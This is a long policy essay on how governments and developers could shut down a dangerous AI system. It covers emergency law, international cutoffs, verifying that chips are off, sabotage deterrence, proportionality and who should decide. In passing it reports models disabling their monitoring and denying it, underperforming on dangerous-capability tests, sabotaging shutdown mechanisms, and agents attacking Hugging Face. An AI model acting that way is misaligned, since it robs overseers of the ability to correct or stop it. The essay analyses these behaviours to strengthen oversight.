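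Britain's emergency energy laws have the same limitation as American ones. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers prohibit the use of electricity, but in a domestic emergency they can do so only if there is an actual or threatened problem with fuel or electricity supplies. They might therefore be able to use the Act against an AI agent attacking the grid, but not against one attacking banks.

The broadest option is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. Such damage includes disruption to supplies of money, water or energy, to communications and to health services, so the Act would fit a rogue agent better than most of the laws above. The regulations can ban activities and allow the government to take or destroy property, so the government could probably use them to order a data center to shut down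 every source of power.

The government normally makes these regulations through the monarch and the Privy Council, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations must be proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with the emergency. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. No government is known to have used this power, so officials would be drafting the first such regulations while the agent was still running. The data centers would never have had to install a shutdown switch or practise using one.

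## Could countries shut down dangerous AI together, or stop each other's?

A government's shutdown order binds the people and companies within its reach, but an AI system's developer, servers and victims may all be in different countries. A government that wants to stop a system abroad can ask the government there to shut it down, or try to sabotage it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither publicly promised to shut anything down.

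### One agent, four governments

Suppose a Chinese company serves its closed model from a rented data center in Malaysia, on chips from the American company Nvidia. An agent that uses the model breaks into hospital networks in Germany.

The developer can withdraw the model remotely without any government's agreement. If the developer refuses or has lost control, the Malaysian government matters most, because its police can enter the building.

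The other three governments have less direct means. Germany can block the data center's traffic on German networks, but a German court order has no direct force in Malaysia, and formal requests for legal help between countries often take months. China can pressure the developer, although its rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China and may not apply to one sold only abroad.

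The United States has influence over the supply of chips. In November 2026 it began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, to keep Chinese firms from using them in data centers there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American officials could block further shipments, but they couldn't stop chips already installed in those data centers unless the chips needed a licence to run.

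A physical cutoff would need only Malaysia's agreement. To find out whether copies were running elsewhere, Germany would also need help from the developer and probably from China. If the agent had already copied itself to servers in Brazil, Germany would have to start again with the Brazilian government.

International law gives Malaysia some reason to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states. Once Germany had told Malaysia about the agent, Malaysia could no longer claim not to know. But the duty has no deadline, and Malaysia might reasonably want evidence before disconnecting a foreign company's machines.

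### How a state could prove its chips are off

If Malaysia cut off the servers, Germany would have some evidence of it almost at once, because the attacks should stop. A lasting halt between rivals is much harder to check. Each would want to know that the other's chips were off and stayed off, and that no other chips were running in secret.

Two papers by MIRI researchers, who favour an international halt to dangerous AI activities, examine how to check that countries are complying with one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades each method by how close it is to being ready for use, and Scher and Thiergart look at how each might fail against a government determined to cheat.

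| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | How many chips are in a building, and whether they are unplugged | The owner can plug them in again after the visit | High |
| Cameras and permanent monitoring | That the chips stay where they are and stay unplugged | The host has to accept constant foreign observation | High |
| Power readings | That a whole site has gone dark | A few chips use too little power to notice | Meters exist, but readings say little about what chips are doing |
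| Tamper-resistant hardware | What a chip is computing, or that it is locked | Someone may extract its secret key | Low |

An unplugged chip is better evidence of a shutdown than an idle one. A camera can show whether a cable is connected but not whether a chip is idle or working, and an idle chip can start work again in seconds. Inspectors also have to check generators and turbines, because a utility's meter doesn't record power generated on site.

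Power readings work best at a large site that is supposed to be completely off. If ordinary servers in a building use 30 megawatts, the 13 chips needed for one copy of a large model would add about 20 kilowatts, or less than 0.1%, which would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Scher and Thiergart think a group of 5,000 chips could contribute to a large training run spread over several sites. Those chips would use about 7.5 megawatts and be much easier to notice.

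Mixed buildings also make a halt more disruptive or expensive. If hospital records and payment systems share a power supply with AI chips, a government has to shut them all down or pay to rewire the building. Foreign inspectors would also see equipment belonging to customers unconnected to AI. It would be cheaper to move AI chips into separate, declared data centers beforehand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates this move as medium, meaning it needs significant work but no new invention.

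A less disruptive arrangement would let the chips run but restrict the connections between them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips keep fast links to one another but have only a slow link to the outside, which is enough to answer users' text requests but too slow for efficient large-scale training. This could preserve many of AI's benefits during a halt to development, but it wouldn't stop a rogue agent that could easily run within one group.

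The hardest thing to prove is that a country has no secret chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. Scher and Thiergart think finding them may be difficult and prefer to track chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. Size probably explains much of the disagreement. A 100-megawatt campus needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide, whereas 13 chips would fit in a cupboard. Tracking gets harder with every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* urges governments to begin soon.

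Inspectors can't confirm that a country has deleted a model. A government could unplug every chip it had declared and still keep the model's weights on a disk.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could verify many agreements very soon if necessary, provided they let inspectors in. Most less intrusive methods need years of research. Cameras and the inspectors' right of entry would have to be in place before an emergency, because negotiating access could take longer than the emergency itself.

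*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI has done serious harm. They shut down the dangerous systems, then build a worldwide monitoring regime. Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips, which rivals could verify more easily by watching a few dozen factories. But existing chips would keep running, so this plan could slow future development without stopping a system already in operation.

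### Calls to slow down, and a channel for warnings

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Perez reports 1,293 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi). They wanted these tools available in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

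Their reason for involving governments was competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses. Countries are in the same position.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm as badly misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic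 immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators. These evaluators could also help in an emergency, because they might know which models a company was running before any official did.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, Perez notes, but governments were much less enthusiastic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. China had a reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out. China would therefore be agreeing to a slower race while it was behind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part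 2* (November 2026) keeps the export controls and calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to two narrower measures at their Washington summit in late September: a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. Other world leaders had proposed controls on AI days earlier, but neither country had joined them, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

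In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident with a nuclear weapon that could start a war. The country whose weapon it was also had to make every effort to make it harmless. The announcement's published wording on AI incidents has no equivalent to that second promise, and it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

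Even a stronger promise would depend on officials knowing whose system was responsible. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital in July, Chinese officials could have called Washington on the first day. American officials would have asked the country's laboratories, but OpenAI might not have known that the agents were its own. It did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A government might also hesitate to send a warning, because doing so would tell a rival that one of its own companies had lost control of a model, and perhaps how.

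The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and the new American chip rule took effect on the day they met.

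### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals are unlikely to keep a voluntary promise to halt. It says they already restrain each other through the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The argument starts from a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Its rivals may be at its mercy if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control, so rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way. They also have the means, because a large AI project depends on data centers, power plants and employees that are hard to protect. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an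 ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. A government that understands this would expect to lose its project and might decide not to start.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to begin with spying and then secretly degrade a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they might openly attack the data center's cooling or power systems with malware, then bomb it, and finally escalate to a wider conflict.

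This is mainly a way to prevent a system from being built. It is less useful against an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere, and RAND's study of last resorts gave a pessimistic assessment of even much larger attacks.

#### Would a rival notice in time?

A dangerous project may look like an ordinary business. Anthropic uses the same pool of computers for research and for serving customers, so a satellite image or an electricity bill wouldn't show whether its machines were answering questions or designing a successor. A rival country might therefore act too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake.

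Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, since a single flaw in an employee's phone or the office chat software may be enough. The threat of sabotage also gives a government leverage to demand inspections, which can distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. This is a good answer for a large project that takes months, but a weaker one if the decisive step is a new method that works on existing machines within weeks.

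MAIM also needs a clear line that a project must not cross. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, but no government has publicly admitted sabotaging a frontier project in response. Supporters of MAIM can say that their line is fully autonomous AI research, which goes further. They can also say that the sabotage is secret, but secret sabotage that looks like bad luck doesn't deter anyone.

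#### Would sabotage lead to war?

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first, on uncertain evidence, while its rival is still doing something the rival considers legitimate. The rival might take an attack on a power plant as the start of a war. It might also hurry to finish its AI project before the next attack.

Sabotage may have to continue for a long time because developers keep saved copies of partly trained weights. Saboteurs would have to corrupt those copies too or attack repeatedly, and each attempt would add to the risk of a miscalculation.

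To reduce the danger, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments tell each other in advance which projects they would respond to and how, build data centers far from cities, and rely on cyberattacks so that they seldom need missiles. They would also keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats might not deter. The paper replies that no government would accept permanent domination by a rival, so the threat of attack exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. That is plausible, but it shows only that governments would be tempted to attack. Stability would depend on how each side reads the other's intentions, and the two largest AI powers have only just agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

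#### Would it be legal?

The United Nations Charter forbids countries to use or threaten force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Self-defence requires an armed attack, or on a broader reading an imminent one, and training a model is neither. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The same limits apply to a public threat to bomb data centers, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be.

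Defenders of MAIM can answer that most sabotage would not count as a use of force. Many governments judge a cyberattack by its effects, so slowing a training run might not qualify, although it could still violate the other country's sovereignty. Malware that destroyed a power plant probably would qualify. Defenders can also point out that no court has held any government responsible for Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. This suggests that a government might get away with sabotage, but not that it has a legal right to commit it.

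The case for force would be somewhat stronger if an escaped agent were already doing serious harm. In the Malaysian example, Germany might argue that Malaysia was unwilling or unable to stop an attack from its territory. The United States and some other countries accept that argument for attacks by armed groups, but many countries reject it, and nobody has tested it on an AI system that no person was directing.

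If Malaysia consented, Germany could help shut down the servers without using force against the country. Governments could consent in advance through a treaty that sets out what evidence would justify a shutdown and who would carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "joint off-switches" as a cooperative alternative to sabotage, but the United States and China have announced no plan to build one.

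## When is a cutoff proportionate, and who should decide?

People can err by failing to use an emergency stop or by using it without good reason. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, Perez recounts, and he died ten days later. But stopping an escalator abruptly can injure the people on it. Officials deciding whether to cut off an AI system face both risks, usually with much less information than those riders had.

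### The proportionality test

Proportionality is a test that courts use to decide whether a government measure goes too far. It began in German administrative law, and courts in the EU, the UK, Canada and many other places now use versions of it. A measure has to meet four conditions:

- It has a legitimate aim.
- It can help achieve that aim.
- No less harmful measure would work as well.
- Its benefits outweigh the harm it does.

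American courts have no general test of this kind, though they ask some of the same questions in free-speech cases and before granting an injunction.

A British case shows how the test can defeat a national security order. In 2009 the UK Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court cancelled the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk. An order against one AI model would face the same objection if competing models could do the same harm.

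Suppose a criminal is using an agent built on a popular commercial model to break into hospital networks. Stopping the break-ins is a legitimate aim, so the choice of cutoff depends on the other three conditions.

| | Block the user | Suspend the model | Cut the data center's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Yes, until the attacker opens another account | Yes, unless another model can do the job | Only if every copy is in the building and the cut includes batteries and generators |
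| Is there a milder way? | Rarely | Usually, by blocking the user or adding a filter | Usually, by disconnecting one tenant's machines |
| Who else suffers? | Almost nobody, if it is the right account | Every customer of the model | Every tenant of the building |
| When would it be proportionate? | On fairly weak evidence | When many attackers are exploiting the same flaw, or the model is acting on its own | When serious harm is imminent and the operator can't or won't act |

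Most disputes would probably be about whether a milder measure was available. Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever gives the order to identify the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. This doesn't require officials to try every milder measure first. If an agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited to see whether blocking a user worked, the block would be less effective than a broader cutoff, and the broader cutoff could qualify as the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident.

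Officials could settle some of these questions in advance. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the response to three classes of severity. This would save time in an emergency, although someone would still have to decide which class it belonged to.

### A worked example

A simple formula makes the balancing step more concrete. Officials should order a cutoff if

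p × e × H > C

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, e is the probability that the cutoff works, H is the harm it would then prevent, and C is the cost of the disruption.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency would cause $10 billion in harm and a cutoff has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the emergency is real, the expected benefit of the cutoff is $5 billion. A cutoff that costs $200 million is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the emergency is real is above 4%, and one that costs $5 million is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.1%. Officials can justify a cheap cutoff on a slight suspicion, and even an expensive one when the emergency is probably not real.

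This only compares a cutoff with doing nothing. Suppose the $5 million cutoff is narrower and has a 40% chance of working, and p is 10%. Its expected net benefit is $395 million, compared with $300 million for the broader one. The broader cutoff is better only when p is above 19.5%, nearly five times the threshold for using it when the only alternative is doing nothing.

Officials could also wait for better evidence. Suppose investigators could establish within a few hours whether the emergency was real. Waiting would avoid spending $200 million on a false alarm, but a real attack would spread in the meantime, making the cutoff less likely to work. If p, the probability that the emergency is real, is 10%, waiting is better as long as the cutoff's chance of success stays above 32%. It probably won't stay that high if the system can copy itself in minutes.

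### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p or e with any precision, because there have been too few emergencies to measure them. Even an excellent monitoring system leaves a lot of doubt about whether an alarm is real. A system might catch every real emergency and give a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If a real emergency occurs once in a thousand days, about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

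An AI system may also interfere with the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their monitoring and then denied it, or deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In another set of more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These were artificial situations, and in more realistic tests the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. But a more capable system could make officials underestimate p and also reduce e, so the formula may be least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

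Deaths are difficult to put into the formula. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would make $10 billion equivalent to about 770 lives. In the formula, a death caused by a cutoff counts the same as a death prevented by it, which courts may not accept. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state could not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. A power cut that was certain to kill hospital patients might raise a similar objection. If H is human extinction, almost any value of p would justify almost any cutoff, so the formula gives little guidance.

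Repeated false alarms are another problem. If officials act whenever p reaches 4%, they will order about 25 cutoffs for each real emergency. On the invented figures, those cutoffs would cost $5 billion in total, which only breaks even. People would also start to ignore the alarms or fight the orders. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed a series of alarms to a familiar problem with the pipes, when the cause was a toxic gas leak that killed four workers.

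### What a cutoff costs other people

Accidents are better evidence of these costs than the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models, because the public model had been on sale for only three days. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. Parametrix, a company that models cloud risks for insurers, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, with healthcare companies losing the most. If a cutoff cost that much in the worked example, it would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain that the emergency was real.

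A fire in Strasbourg in March 2021 suggests what can happen to other tenants when a whole site loses power. The fire destroyed one data center of the French company OVHcloud, but the entire site lost power, including two data centers that the fire had not damaged. The internet research company Netcraft counted about 3.6 million websites that went offline, and some customers permanently lost data because they had no backup elsewhere. The site had no single power switch, and responders took about three hours to shut everything off.

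Cutting the power can also destroy the logs of what the AI system did. Without them, investigators may be unable to find other copies of the system, and a court may be unable to tell whether the emergency was real.

Some costs continue after a halt ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. One study that Perez cites put the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs, although a federal report at the time estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced it with a similar one. Officials who suspended every frontier model because one had misbehaved could expect a similar legal challenge.

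### How aviation and rail regulators act on partial evidence

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on their software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

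China grounded the model the next day and European regulators the day after that. The FAA, the last major regulator to act, followed on March 13. By then it had wreckage evidence and satellite data suggesting that the two flights had behaved similarly, and it cited a possible shared cause rather than waiting for investigators to establish one. The order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could land as planned.

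The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA lifted it only after setting out the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. It had handled the Boeing 787 similarly in 2013, after two battery incidents. As Perez points out, neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first. The aircraft could return once the operators had dealt with the danger.

Officials who regulate AI could copy much of this, but the FAA had advantages they lack. It had clear legal power, its own engineers, and flight data from many aircraft. Most passengers could take another plane, and a grounded plane stays on the ground. Even so, the FAA acted late. Grounding the aircraft after the first crash would have saved the 157 people killed in the second, though many people would have seen it as an overreaction.

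Sometimes regulators can act quickly without stopping an industry. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions required. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

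Canada issued an emergency directive 17 days later, and US regulators issued their own order in early August. Both came about a year before Canadian investigators published their findings. The orders let trains keep running but changed how railways had to secure them when parked. Canada, for example, banned leaving a locomotive unattended on a main line if it was attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

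The firefighters had stopped the engine without knowing what depended on it. Someone who shuts down an AI agent that controls pumps, furnaces or hospital equipment could make the same mistake. A shutdown order therefore needs to specify who will take over and what condition the equipment must be in after the agent stops.

### What officials would need to know

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times. Across the four runs, 50 participants, including 17 current or former US officials, played the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security.

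In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it.

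Participants also didn't know how to shut down the most dangerous equipment without shutting down everything, or whether the government could do either. They had no list of the infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They wanted estimates of the economic and social side effects, but nobody could provide them. They worried about public panic and, once they learned that the attacker was an AI, about its goals.

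The second half of the scenario was set a week later, when investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that were spreading around the world. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. A cutoff depends less on attribution than a military response does. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its systems without knowing whose they were. Responders need to know where a system is running, but they can often work out who is to blame later.

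These two-hour exercises required no preparation and used an extreme scenario. They are good evidence of what experienced people would ask in a crisis, but not of which answers would work.

A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found few agreed answers to these questions and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports, and give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns. In their view, developers should prepare fast, flexible containment measures and regularly practise passing a warning up to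 someone who can act on it. They warn that even good containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

### Who should decide?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The candidates for using it have very different strengths.

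| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Minutes | Best on its own models | Poor, since it loses money by stopping | Acting too late |
| A cyber or homeland security agency | Hours | Strong on attacks, weaker on models | Limited, since it answers to the president | An overbroad or political order |
| A technical AI institute | Hours, to give advice | Strong on testing models | Mixed, since it relies on developers for access | Losing that access |
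| A specialised regulator | Hours to days | Strong, once it has hired the staff | Potentially good | Growing too close to the industry |
| A court | A day to several weeks | Weak, since it relies on the parties' evidence | Strong | Acting too late, or after hearing only one side |
| The president | Minutes to hours | Borrowed from advisers | None | Punishing a company or its views |

The developer has to be able to act alone because nobody else is as fast. But in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND's Michael Vermeer says "the incentives are just not aligned" for companies to use a switch. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that most laboratories already have ways to shut down their systems, but lawmakers would need to make such measures compulsory.

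A legal duty might not be enough either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but Perez notes that they do so only about 3% of the time. Companies would do better to decide in advance exactly what will make them stop, and to let junior staff raise the alarm. California's refinery rules are a useful model because they let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

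A cyber agency such as CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, already has contacts with utilities, hospitals and network companies. But it knows less about how frontier models behave, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows more about the models but has fewer of those contacts. By May 2026 it had voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers, which might share less with it if it could also shut down their models. It would be more useful as an adviser, required to give a quick written opinion on the danger and on whether a narrower measure would work.

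A specialised regulator, like the FAA, would eventually be better placed to hold the power. It could build a technical staff, inspect companies before an emergency and develop a record of consistent decisions. But it might come to depend too much on the companies it regulates, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX when it relied heavily on Boeing to assess its own aircraft. Its independence from the president would also be hard to guarantee. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of supposedly independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

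The president can act faster than any other public official and can coordinate several departments. But he could also use a shutdown to reward allies or punish critics, and he is the hardest official to overrule. The Washington Examiner reported that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Intelligence agencies could help with attribution, which the RAND participants badly wanted. But a presidential announcement cannot create a legal power to shut down a private company's system.

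Courts are the most independent decision-makers but the least suited to acting first. As a compromise, US environmental law normally requires the Environmental Protection Agency to ask a court to stop pollution that poses an imminent danger, but lets it issue its own order for up to 60 days if there isn't time to go to court. By contrast, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site without going to court.

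For AI, it would probably work best to divide these tasks. The developer would stop its own system immediately. If it didn't, or couldn't, an agency could issue a short-term order after getting technical advice, and a court would review the order within days. The agency would still have a great deal of power for those few days, so the limits on its orders matter as much as the choice of agency.

### Safeguards

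Perez proposes emergency legislation that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order companies to interrupt a particular activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The orders could go to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. Before the system went into use, every company whose help would be needed to stop it would have to agree to a plan for doing so.

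This answers two of Klaassen and Frazier's questions, at least on paper. The order would have to specify what to stop, and "serious, imminent harm" is a recognisable legal standard. But this doesn't fully answer who decides, because the United States has no agency responsible for overseeing AI systems.

**Outside triggers.** Under most current rules, the company running a system decides whether the system is dangerous enough to stop. Perez would give more weight to hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, since they may see a failure before the developer does. If one of them presented credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. These organisations would report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time, whereas EU law makes them tell the developer first.

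Perez also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, doubts that evaluators working inside the companies would be objective, and would rather make the companies publish more about how they build and test their models, according to The Indian Express. These ideas could work together, because evaluators can see problems that a company wouldn't publish, and publication lets others check the evaluators' claims.

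A written explanation of a cutoff makes it easier for the company to correct the fault and for a court to detect an abuse. The explanation can be short at first, and sensitive evidence can go to the judge in private.

The company also has to know that the order is real. In one test, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. Perez argues that the check on an order must work independently of the agent, so that the agent can neither decide whether to obey a valid order nor disable the mechanism that enforces it. An agency and a company could, for example, exchange digital keys in advance and confirm each order by telephone. They would also need a backup way to confirm orders, since an attack might disable the telephones.

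**Expiry and restart.** Perez wants each order to lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary. This stops an official from leaving a company shut down through neglect or spite, but it could also let a dangerous system restart because somebody missed a deadline. The 737 MAX, by contrast, could not fly until its operators had made the repairs, however long that took. An AI law could combine the two approaches. An emergency order could last perhaps a few days, and a longer suspension could require a judge's approval and a specific list of repairs.

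Perez would have each order state those conditions and say who can certify that the company has met them. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government had to work this out during the shutdown. A developer that certifies its own repair has a conflict of interest. If only the agency can certify repairs, it needs enough staff to avoid keeping a repaired system offline.

A company should be able to challenge a cutoff order within days, but it should have to obey in the meantime because an AI agent could escape during the dispute. The reviewer should judge the order on what officials knew when they issued it. If officials expect a court to condemn every false alarm, they may wait too long to act, as the FAA did.

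Compensation could reduce resistance to a cutoff, particularly among the other tenants of a data center. Many governments pay farmers for animals slaughtered to control a disease, partly to encourage early reports of an outbreak. But paying a developer whose carelessness caused the emergency would reward the wrong behaviour. Boeing compensated the airlines after the 737 MAX grounding. A similar rule for AI could require a developer at fault to compensate its customers and neighbouring tenants, and require the government to pay when it ordered a cutoff without reasonable grounds. Losses from a reasonable order that turns out to be a false alarm are harder to assign, but a fund paid for by the largest developers could cover some of them.

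**Drills.** After the escalator death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case proves little, but awareness and practice cost little compared with most other safeguards. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises RAND ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Discussion exercises like these can expose confusion over who is in charge, but they can't test whether the telephone numbers work or whether a cloud company can find the right machines.

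Perez also proposes ways to prepare for a stop that fails. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as assessing emergency patients, approving payments or supplying water. Machinery under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone present could use. Some irreversible actions, such as large transfers or deletions, would be delayed so that a person could cancel them. Organisations would keep copies of essential records where the agent couldn't reach them.

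These preparations cost money even if no emergency happens, and delays would be harmful in some work. But being prepared also makes a cutoff easier to justify. In the worked example, if hospitals and businesses could cope well enough to reduce the cost of the broad cutoff from $200 million to $50 million, officials could order it when the chance of a real emergency was above 1% instead of 4%.
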